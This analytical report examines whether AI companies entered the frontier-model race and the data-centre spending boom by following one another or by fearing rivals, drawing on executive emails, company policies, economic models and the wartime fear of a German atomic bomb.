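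The founders had little evidence of their own that they could build such a system. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Musk's knowledge of the danger came from watching DeepMind, the laboratory Google had bought in 2014. He guessed that, given DeepMind's resources, its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won.

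A 10 per cent chance justifies entering a race only if defeat would be terrible. In the earlier example of a race for a prize of 100, a company that faces one rival and puts q at 10 per cent should enter only if the rival's victory would lose it more than 700, seven times the prize. Musk seems to have thought the stakes were roughly that high. He and Altman had learned something from DeepMind's progress, but they were setting up a non-profit, so they weren't entering on the strength of Google's spending as evidence that AI would be profitable.

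Altman's email was also a pitch to Musk as a potential funder, so Altman had a reason to choose an argument Musk would like. Musk's later messages suggest that the fear was real. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he was still complaining that humanity's future was in the hands of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to an email listed by Tech Emails.

OpenAI's arrival immediately made competition more expensive. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000 each.

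### Microsoft turns OpenAI down, then invests

Microsoft twice had to decide how much to spend on OpenAI, and it feared a rival both times. In August 2017 Altman asked for about $300 million of computing, by his estimate, to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. But Microsoft's executives also worried about Amazon. The chief scientist's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and then share a big innovation with Microsoft's competitors, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*. Microsoft declined anyway, and OpenAI used Google's computers.

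In July 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. A month earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had explained why he had changed his mind about AI in an email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own researchers competed at what he saw as "game-playing stunts". Then Microsoft tried to reproduce BERT-large, a language model whose design Google had published. It took about six months because Microsoft's infrastructure wasn't up to the task, and Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started.

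So Microsoft's private evidence about the gap came from its own attempt to copy Google. Microsoft could also see that models like BERT had raised one question-answering score on Google Search by 10 percentage points, and Scott found Gmail's autocomplete "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

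In 2018, Microsoft's executives saw little value in OpenAI's research, and the threat of losing OpenAI to Amazon wasn't enough to persuade them to support it. A year later, they had evidence that large language models improved products, and a rival was already using them. This resembles the company in the race for a prize of 100 that needed both better evidence and a large possible loss before it would enter. The comparison is imperfect because the feared rival had changed and Microsoft got better terms in 2019, including exclusive cloud rights and a licence to the technology. But Microsoft wasn't ignoring its own evidence to follow a crowd. Its executives wrote about products and customers, and didn't argue that someone else would build AI anyway.

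Nadella later testified that Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI rather than back OpenAI. He also testified that he and Scott had thought OpenAI's work on language models more promising than other approaches. If so, they were relying on their own judgement of the technology, though Nadella gave this account after the investment had succeeded.

### Google had the technology already

Google already had its own evidence that chatbots could work when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) reports that Jeff Dean, head of AI, replied that such systems "can make stuff up".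 Dean also said that Google had more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was therefore moving more conservatively, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

Dean thought that ChatGPT met a need people seemed to have. Google had inferred this from what users did rather than from OpenAI's decision to launch. Within weeks, management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto new AI products, according to New York Times reporting recounted in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. In February 2023 Google demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Fortune (2023) reported that an employee called the launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed.

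In 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, because it still had many problems. He was speaking in hindsight, and the claim flatters a company that had been beaten, but it fits what executives had said in December 2022. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports the remark alongside Altman's own alarm three years after Google's, when OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to work on ChatGPT. By Pichai's account, OpenAI led Google to release a chatbot sooner, but Google would probably have released one anyway.

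Google launched its chatbot while still doubting its accuracy, as a company that feared a rival would. But ChatGPT had also shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, at least from a start-up, which was new information for a company worried about its reputation.

### Anthropic and xAI

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 had better evidence of their own than any other founders described here. Anthropic explains in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of them had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that larger models trained on more data improved predictably. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. They therefore didn't need to infer from other companies' behaviour that bigger models would be better.

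Anthropic's stated reason for building frontier models was that safety researchers need them. Some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on large ones. This reasoning depends on rivals less directly than Altman's argument did, because studying the frontier would be less urgent if nobody else were pushing it forward. Anthropic published this explanation two years after its founding, when it had investors and a product to consider, so it is a less reliable record of its motives than a private email.

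Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 but kept it for research. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed, so the release, though not the training, depended on what others had done.

Musk's xAI is harder to interpret. Fortune (2023) reports that he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, and by September 2020 he was publicly complaining that Microsoft had in effect captured it. He registered xAI in Nevada in early March 2023. About two weeks later he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause work for six months on systems stronger than GPT-4. When he presented the company that July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would build it himself. Altman had made nearly the same argument to him in 2015,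 before OpenAI became one of the rivals Musk feared.

### China's hundred models

ChatGPT's success showed Chinese companies that people wanted chatbots. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so it wasn't taking those customers from them. They could therefore learn from OpenAI while mainly fearing competition from each other.

In February 2023 Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, offered 50 million dollars of his own money to build a Chinese OpenAI. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie, in March, and Alibaba followed in April. By late May, a research institute under the science ministry had counted 79 Chinese large language models. In October, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put the number at 238. The press called this rush the "war of a hundred models". Both figures overstate how many developers were competing at the frontier, since many of the models were small, served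 a single industry or were adapted from another developer's model.

Some participants thought at the time that the rush was foolish. In May 2023 Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, told shareholders that in an industrial revolution it hardly matters who produces the light bulb a month earlier, and that some companies seemed to be hurrying to lift their share prices. Tencent released its own model that September. In November Li said that repeatedly developing foundation models was a huge waste of society's resources, and in July 2024 he complained again about the computing power the competition had used. He had a point, but Baidu was selling access to its own model, Ernie, so any company that gave up its model was a potential customer.

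Funding decisions were less independent than the number of models suggests. Alibaba and Tencent each built their own models and invested in the start-ups Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan. An investor with shares in four rivals doesn't have to believe that any one of them will probably win, and its investments are not four separate judgements. Local governments also helped with state-backed investment funds and vouchers for computing. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

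Some entrants soon dropped out. Wang fell ill, and Meituan bought his start-up within months of its founding. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee said that his company, 01.AI, would stop training the largest models and leave them to the big technology companies. Baichuan shifted its focus to medicine. Others, including Moonshot and Zhipu, kept training large models.

DeepSeek does not fit the herding explanation well. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund that had gathered about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021. When he started DeepSeek in 2023, he said he was pursuing general AI, largely out of curiosity, and he paid for it from the fund because venture capitalists wanted a quicker return. ChatGPT may have influenced when he started the company, but he had bought the chips on his own judgement before ChatGPT existed.

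DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American systems, and anyone could download it free. A start-up with a weaker model could build its products on R1 and save the cost of training. DeepSeek's success therefore made entry less attractive to other companies, as crowding predicts. Lee announced 01.AI's retreat a couple of weeks before R1 appeared, so R1 can't have started the departures, but it gave the remaining companies another reason to leave.

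### The laboratories of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's free model made it less worthwhile to build another Chinese one, but its success drew at least one company in the United States into the race. Reflection AI, founded by former DeepMind researchers, raised two billion dollars in October 2025 to build open frontier models. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, called DeepSeek and other Chinese models a wake-up call and argued that without an American response, someone else would set the world's standard.

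Other new laboratories grew out of existing ones. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, or for the Superintelligence Labs that Meta set up in 2025. These people had worked inside a frontier company, so their decision to build another is better evidence about the technology than an outsider's would be. But they had all seen much the same things there, so their decisions weren't independent evidence. Meta's laboratory is a different case because Meta was already in the race. It had built large models for years, had fallen behind, and was spending to catch up.

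Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. He had argued for years that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence, so he joined the rush to found AI companies without sharing the judgement behind most of it.

### Was it a cascade?

The founders and executives in these records usually saw much more than one another's choices, which makes a cascade less likely. Anthropic's founders had measured how models improve with size, Scott had a rival's scores on a test that Microsoft tracked, and everyone could try ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Microsoft also had private information. GeekWire reports that in early 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had hit its limit of six million daily users and turned away 50 million people trying to sign up. But these numbers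 came too late to explain Microsoft's $10 billion investment that January, which the two companies had begun negotiating the previous summer.

User numbers show that people want a product, but not that it will earn back the cost of training it. The companies had much less evidence about that, and a board could easily have mistaken its competitors' confidence for knowledge. A cascade here would be a company going ahead because so many others had, even though its own analysts expected it to lose money. None of these records shows such a case. Ma's remark about share prices comes closest, but it fits pressure from investors at least as well as learning from competitors.

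Apple had no frontier model of its own as late as spring 2026, which counts against a cascade that drew in every company. An analyst quoted by Sherwood News expected Apple to make about $15 billion a year by distributing other companies' AI to its customers. With 2.5 billion devices in use, Apple can sell whatever the winner makes, so it has a smaller D, the loss when a rival wins. We would expect such a company to stay out if D decides who enters. But Apple may equally have tried and failed, since it had promised a much better assistant than it had delivered.

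### Offers to slow down if others do

Someone who entered only because of rivals should be willing to slow down if the rivals do. By 2026 many people in the industry were saying they would be. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support the tools for slowing down together. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge could change what companies do even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

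When Dario Amodei called for pacing that September, Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down immediately without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt.

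*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This doesn't slow either company down, so it is little evidence of whether they would slow down. But it would make a slowdown easier to check, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend.

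Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that wants to race can safely offer to stop if everyone else does. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more informative. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore acting on what it expected its rivals to do.

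An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it still believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
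| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and careless | None to delay |

This is almost exactly how a company would behave in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model, where each side pauses if it expects the other to pause. The weakness is that Anthropic decides for itself whether the circumstances apply, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. It can also change the policy, and it issued three more versions between April and May 2026.

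Rivals weren't the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also blames a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting models from the most capable spy agencies, might have been impossible for any company to achieve alone, even one with no competitors. Still, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Many outsiders who follow the company think it simply broke its word, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

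### "Someone else will build it anyway"

The obvious objection to this argument is that it is convenient, because it lets people do what they already want to do, and make a fortune, while holding someone else responsible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He also points out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down.

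Altman and Musk, who had both warned that AI could be dangerous, made this argument. Microsoft's executives, who were mainly worried about search results and cloud customers, never mentioned it in these emails. Only someone who thinks a product may be a disaster has to explain why they are building it. We would expect this pattern whether the fear was sincere or the argument was an excuse, so it doesn't show which is true.

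The argument for entering can be tested whatever the motives of the people who make it. Suppose a careless laboratory, left to itself, has an 80 per cent chance of building a dangerous technology, and a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster if it succeeds. The overall risk is 16 per cent. If a more careful laboratory enters, one of them is certain to succeed, but the chance of disaster falls to 15 per cent, so entry helps slightly. Entry would increase the risk if the careless laboratory had only a 60 per cent chance of succeeding alone, because the risk without the newcomer would then be 12 per cent. It would also increase the risk if competition led both laboratories to cut corners, so that the chance of disaster stayed at 20 per cent.

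The argument in Altman's email relied heavily on the claim that somebody would "almost definitely" build advanced AI eventually, and he may have been right. But OpenAI was founded to get there before Google, and its chatbot then hurried Google into launching one. The chatbot's success also helped set off the Chinese contest and gave Musk a reason to start xAI. Each newcomer could cite the others as proof that AI was coming anyway, although part of that proof existed because earlier entrants had made the same argument.

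People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. Anthropic kept Claude off the market in 2022, when it might have launched a chatbot before OpenAI did, and it probably gave up a good deal by waiting. Musk's conduct is harder to explain. In May 2026, Sherwood News reported that Anthropic was buying most of the computing capacity in xAI's Colossus data centre, and it is odd to sell that to a competitor in a race one must not lose. Perhaps he feared Anthropic less than he feared Google and OpenAI, or he needed the money.

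## Is the spending on data centres a herd or a contest?

Anthropic could rent computing power from xAI because xAI had already built an enormous data centre. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, do most of this kind of building. Their capital spending between the start of 2023 and June 2026 came to $1.1 trillion, according to the Chinese financial news report *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (金融界, 2026). The table shows how their spending plans for 2026 changed during the year, using figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

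| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October plans add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, but not all of this is for AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to parts of the company outside its cloud business.

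These four companies and the software company Oracle have also committed to spending more than $3 trillion in future years, by Bloomberg's count. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), another Chinese report, breaks this down into about $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, and some of its leases run for 30 years. The total includes a few things that have little to do with data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and Amazon's content licences.

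Even very profitable companies are running short of cash to pay for data centres. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a large stock of chips for sale. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

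### The case for building too much

On 23 July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that for Google "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that the infrastructure would be widely useful to the company even if it had built too much. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he thought the risk of investing too little was higher.

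Suppose a company will waste 50 if it builds a data centre and strong demand doesn't arrive, and lose 200 if it doesn't build and strong demand does arrive. It should build if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 20 per cent. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Pichai and Zuckerberg were comparing the costs of these two mistakes. They weren't saying how likely the demand was, or that other companies' spending had made them more confident of it, so a company could accept their argument without knowing what its competitors were spending.

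The argument doesn't prove that they feared a rival, either, since a monopolist that ran out of computing power would also lose sales. Andy Jassy of Amazon told investors in October 2026 that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". He could have meant that competitors would take the customers, or that the customers wanted the capacity now. All three men were also defending heavy spending to investors, which gave them a reason to stress the risk of spending too little.

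Some executives' statements are hard to reconcile with a cascade. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the investment boom had "elements of irrationality". Someone who had concluded from other companies' spending that AI was a good investment wouldn't normally call that spending partly irrational. The remark could still fit a contest, because a company can think its rivals are spending too much and still be afraid of losing to them.

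Goswami treats the decision as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two companies does better by investing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. He ranks a company's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1:

- It invests and its rival does not: 4.
- Neither invests: 3.
- Both invest: 2.
- Its rival invests and it does not: 1.

If this ranking is right, a company would invest whether or not it expected its rival to. Each of the two companies at the start of this report would have stayed out if it had been sure the other would too. Reassurance would have been enough for them, but Goswami's companies would need an enforceable agreement. He chose the ranking by judgement rather than measurement, and he accepts that it would change if further investment brought smaller improvements in AI.

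### A contest in which nobody is mistaken

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, have tried to work out how much of the spending is excessive. Their working paper, *The AI investment race* (July 2026), models companies competing for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. A company that invests more has a better chance of winning one of these positions, but part of its gain is revenue that its competitors would otherwise have had, and it has no reason to count their loss as a cost.

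An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to too much building. Three companies build data centres that cost 10 each. Early centres serve the most valuable uses of AI, and later ones serve less valuable uses. Customers spread evenly across the centres, so each one earns the same amount, 34 minus the total number of centres.

The three companies make the most combined profit with 12 centres, four each. Each centre then earns 22, for a profit of 12, so each company makes 48. If one company builds a fifth, the profit per centre falls to 11. That company now makes 55, a gain of 7, while the other two make 44 each, a combined loss of 8. The extra centre lowers the three companies' total profit by 1, even though the company that built it is better off.

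The others have the same incentive, so they all keep building until each has six centres, when a seventh would reduce its owner's profit from 36 to 35. The total is then 18 centres, one and a half times the best number, and each company makes 36 instead of 48. The companies overbuild without copying each other, and each knows exactly what the centres will earn.

No company in the example builds more because a rival has. If two of the companies built eight centres each, the best number for the third would fall from six to four. Companies in a contest can together invest too much even when each treats a rival's spending as a reason to spend less.

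The BIS model is more elaborate and uses data from company accounts and published deals. Under what the paper calls a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. I chose the example's numbers to give the same ratio, so the match is not further evidence. If the BIS ratio applied to the four companies' plans for 2026, about $240 billion of the spending would be excessive.

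Where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy only a little more AI when it gets cheaper, the paper puts investment at about three times the efficient amount. Extra capacity then adds little to the industry's revenue, and a company that expands mostly takes business from others. In the extreme case, total revenue is fixed. Three companies sharing revenue of 270 in proportion to the number of data centres each has would build six each, at a total cost of 180, although a few centres would have brought in the same 270.

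The model assumes that the spending is a contest, so these ratios measure how wasteful it is in that case but can't test whether it is one. They also depend on how much AI benefits people who don't pay for it. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that AI creates far more value than its developers can charge for, so private companies will invest too little. In the example, if every centre also brought outsiders a benefit worth 12, 18 centres would be the right number. Both effects could easily be at work, and nobody has measured the benefit to outsiders well enough to say which is larger.

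### Debt and circular deals

In the BIS model, companies rush to invest early to get a head start, and they borrow to do it. This makes a bust more likely, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. AI chips have few uses outside AI, so companies that have to sell them in a downturn will be selling them to other companies in the same trouble.

Suppose a company borrows 60 to help buy chips for 100. If only that company gets into difficulty, it might sell the chips for 70 and repay the loan. If every AI company is selling chips at the same time, it might get 40, and its lender would lose 20. The lender may then refuse to lend to the next company, even one whose data centres are fully used.

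Many of the companies also own shares in one another. Chip makers and cloud companies buy shares in AI laboratories, which promise to buy chips or computing power in return. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) calls this circular financing. In September 2025, for example, the chip maker Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief acknowledged that most of the money would go back to Nvidia. Nvidia has since reportedly reduced its commitment to $30 billion, according to Goswami.

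The BIS economists worry mainly that one company's failure could spread to others through these deals. The deals also make it harder to learn from what companies do. An order from OpenAI looks like a customer's independent judgement that it needs the chips, but the seller may have supplied part of the money. An investor who treats Nvidia's stake and OpenAI's order as two independent signs of confidence may be counting the same one twice. But Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such arrangements could account for at most 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue by 2027.

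The BIS annual report applies the contest model to the whole industry. The more money companies commit, the less combined revenue they have left after investment and debt costs. That amount can become negative if AI is half as productive as they expected and some of the financing unravels, even though each company made a sensible decision.

### Signs of following

All four companies raised their spending plans between January and July 2026, but they may not have been following one another. They report their results within about two weeks of one another, so their announcements would bunch together even if each had decided alone. They also buy the same equipment, and a shortage of memory chips raised hardware prices, so some of the increase probably covered higher prices rather than more computing. In October their plans diverged slightly, when Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion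 and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount.

Shareholders might have pushed the companies into this spending. In models of reputational herding, an executive who fears being wrong alone has a reason to match competitors' budgets. By 2026, though, many investors seemed to want less spending. Alphabet's shares fell in July after it raised its spending plan, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). At the end of October, fears about the cost of AI helped to take $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The companies kept spending. Investor pressure may have mattered more in 2023 and 2024, and many contracts the companies signed then still bind them.

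Surveys show that fear of falling behind is common among companies that buy AI. When IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, 64 per cent said this fear led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Global Finance, a business magazine, describes a survey in which 43 per cent of respondents worried about losing their advantage to early adopters. More of them, 52 per cent, named cutting costs and working more efficiently as the main reasons to invest, which a company could want even without competitors.

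These respondents mostly don't build data centres, but their motives matter because they are customers of the companies that do. An insurer that buys AI services because other insurers bought them adds as much to Amazon's revenue as one that tested the software and found it useful. Amazon can then point to real sales as its reason for building, even if some of its customers never checked whether AI was worth the money.

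### Signs of independent judgement

The builders have their own evidence that people want what they are building. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. Meta has no cloud business, but it credits AI with making its advertising more effective, and its second-quarter revenue rose 28 per cent from a year earlier.

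Growing revenue may still not cover the cost. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simple condition for AI investment to pay its way. Each year's AI revenue must be at least

capital spending ÷ useful life of the equipment + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Suppose a company buys equipment for 120 that lasts six years, which is about how long Alphabet expects its servers to last. Running it costs 10 a year, and investors want a return of 10 per cent. In the first year the company needs revenue of 42, made up of 20 for depreciation, 10 for running costs and 12 for investors. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, depreciation rises to 40 a year and the company needs 62.

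By Goswami's figures, the four companies invested about $560 billion in AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025 and took in roughly $35 billion in AI revenue. Much of the equipment had only just started working, however, and the revenue figure probably leaves out gains like Meta's. Future revenue depends heavily on a few customers. 金融界 points out that the return on the investment depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising enough money to honour their contracts for computing power.

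*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* describes the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers it already has. Such spending can make sense even if it brings in no new revenue. Revenue growth is therefore a poor guide to motives, since a company may invest because it fears a rival and then report excellent sales.

Shortages are better evidence of demand than forecasts. Goswami reports that in 2024 less than 1 per cent of the rentable data-centre space in Northern Virginia, the largest American market, was empty. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had received many offers from companies wanting to rent its computing power. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan only because other companies delivered capacity late.

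But a shortage also gives companies a reason to reserve more than they need. The BIS annual report warns that they are signing long contracts to secure future supplies, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected. If a region has only enough electricity for one more large data centre, a company may sign for it early to keep a rival from getting it. To an outsider, this preemption looks the same as building for customers who are already waiting.

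The falling cost of AI could support either side. Goswami reports that the price of running a model of a given ability fell about a thousandfold between 2021 and 2025. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If each task needs a tenth of the hardware, demand for hardware grows only if people do more than ten times as many tasks. So far they have, and a company that expects this to continue has good reason to build. A company that doesn't expect it but builds anyway would fit the case in the BIS model where investment is three times too high.

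One could also try to infer companies' beliefs from their spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the biggest spenders would be risking bankruptcy if they did not expect profits to grow in proportion to their spending. They calculate how large a productivity boom would match the rise in investment, which shows how optimistic the companies would have to be if expected profit were their only motive. If a third of the spending comes from the contest for position, as the BIS baseline implies, the companies may be less optimistic than that.

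### Apple's much smaller bill

Apple spent about $13 billion on capital investment in its 2025 financial year, roughly 6 per cent of what Amazon plans for 2026. It could see the other companies' budgets but didn't try to match them. As with frontier models, a likely reason is that Apple has less to lose than the others if a rival wins.

Staying out hasn't protected Apple completely. In July 2026 it warned that higher component costs would hurt its revenue and profit margins, and its shares fell 6.3 per cent. The data-centre builders had helped cause the shortage of memory chips, so their spending was a payoff externality for Apple. But it gave Apple no reason to start building, because Apple would have paid the higher prices either way and would have needed even more of the expensive chips if it had built data centres. In this respect, other companies' spending makes entry less attractive,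 as crowding does.

### What a bust or a boom would prove

A collapse of the boom would not by itself show that the companies had been following one another blindly. The BIS model produces busts without any copying, and companies that judge the evidence separately can all be unlucky together. The size of the news that sets off a bust would be a better clue. If one mildly disappointing report made every company cancel its plans, that would suggest that their confidence had rested on very little evidence, as it does in a cascade. Debt makes this harder to judge, because a small piece of bad news can also bring down a company that has borrowed too much.

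A long and profitable boom wouldn't show that the companies had judged well, either. A cascade can lead companies to the right choice, and a contest can be wasteful even when everyone in it makes money, as the three companies did with their 18 centres. Profits would show that AI was valuable, but not that the industry had needed so many data centres to provide it.

Data centres that proved useful long after their owners had gone bankrupt would not settle the question either. Goswami expects something like this, and compares AI with the British railway boom of the 1840s. Railway investors hoped for dividends of 10 per cent and got about 2, but the country kept the track. The comparison is imperfect because about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, most of which will be worn out or obsolete within six years. Even where the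 buildings last, it might have been cheaper for society to build them later.

A better test would be a large spender forced to cut back for a reason unrelated to AI, like the company barred over an accounting fraud in the earlier example. In a contest, its rivals might build less because they had less to fear, or more because they could now win its customers. Microsoft's cut in October isn't such a test, because it was small and Microsoft still wanted the capacity.

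## Have feared rivals really been racing?

Someone who enters a race for fear of a rival is mistaken if the rival was never going to run, but the decision can still be reasonable. In the first example of two companies, a company lost 5 by building when its rival stayed out and 10 by staying out when its rival built, so it made sense to build if the chance of the rival building was more than one in three. When the chance is only slightly higher than that, a company that builds will find nearly two times in three that it had no opponent.

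Outsiders cannot yet check most of what AI companies and governments believe about each other. The early nuclear age is easier to study because historians now know a good deal about what each side feared and what the other was doing.

### The German bomb

In 1939, physicists outside Germany had good reasons to worry about a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed in the country, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Albert Einstein mentioned the halt in sales in a letter to President Roosevelt that August. These facts didn't prove that Germany was building a bomb, but outsiders might have seen much the same signs if it were.

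Belfield and Ruhl describe the American atomic bomb project as a mistaken "sprint" in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Most of the scientists who pushed for the project did so mainly because they feared a Nazi bomb. But in June 1942, the same summer that the American army took over the project, Hitler decided against a sprint of his own. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Some research continued, but Germany's last experimental reactor had still not sustained a chain reaction when the war ended.

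In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the advancing Allied armies through Europe, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to having one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project that December because he had joined it only to keep Hitler from having the sole bomb. By the earlier test for motives, news about the rival changed his decision, although he had learned nothing new about the technology. Few of his colleagues knew what Alsos had found, but everybody knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the work still went on. By then the project had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan,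 it had spent most of two billion dollars, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled that many scientists simply wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

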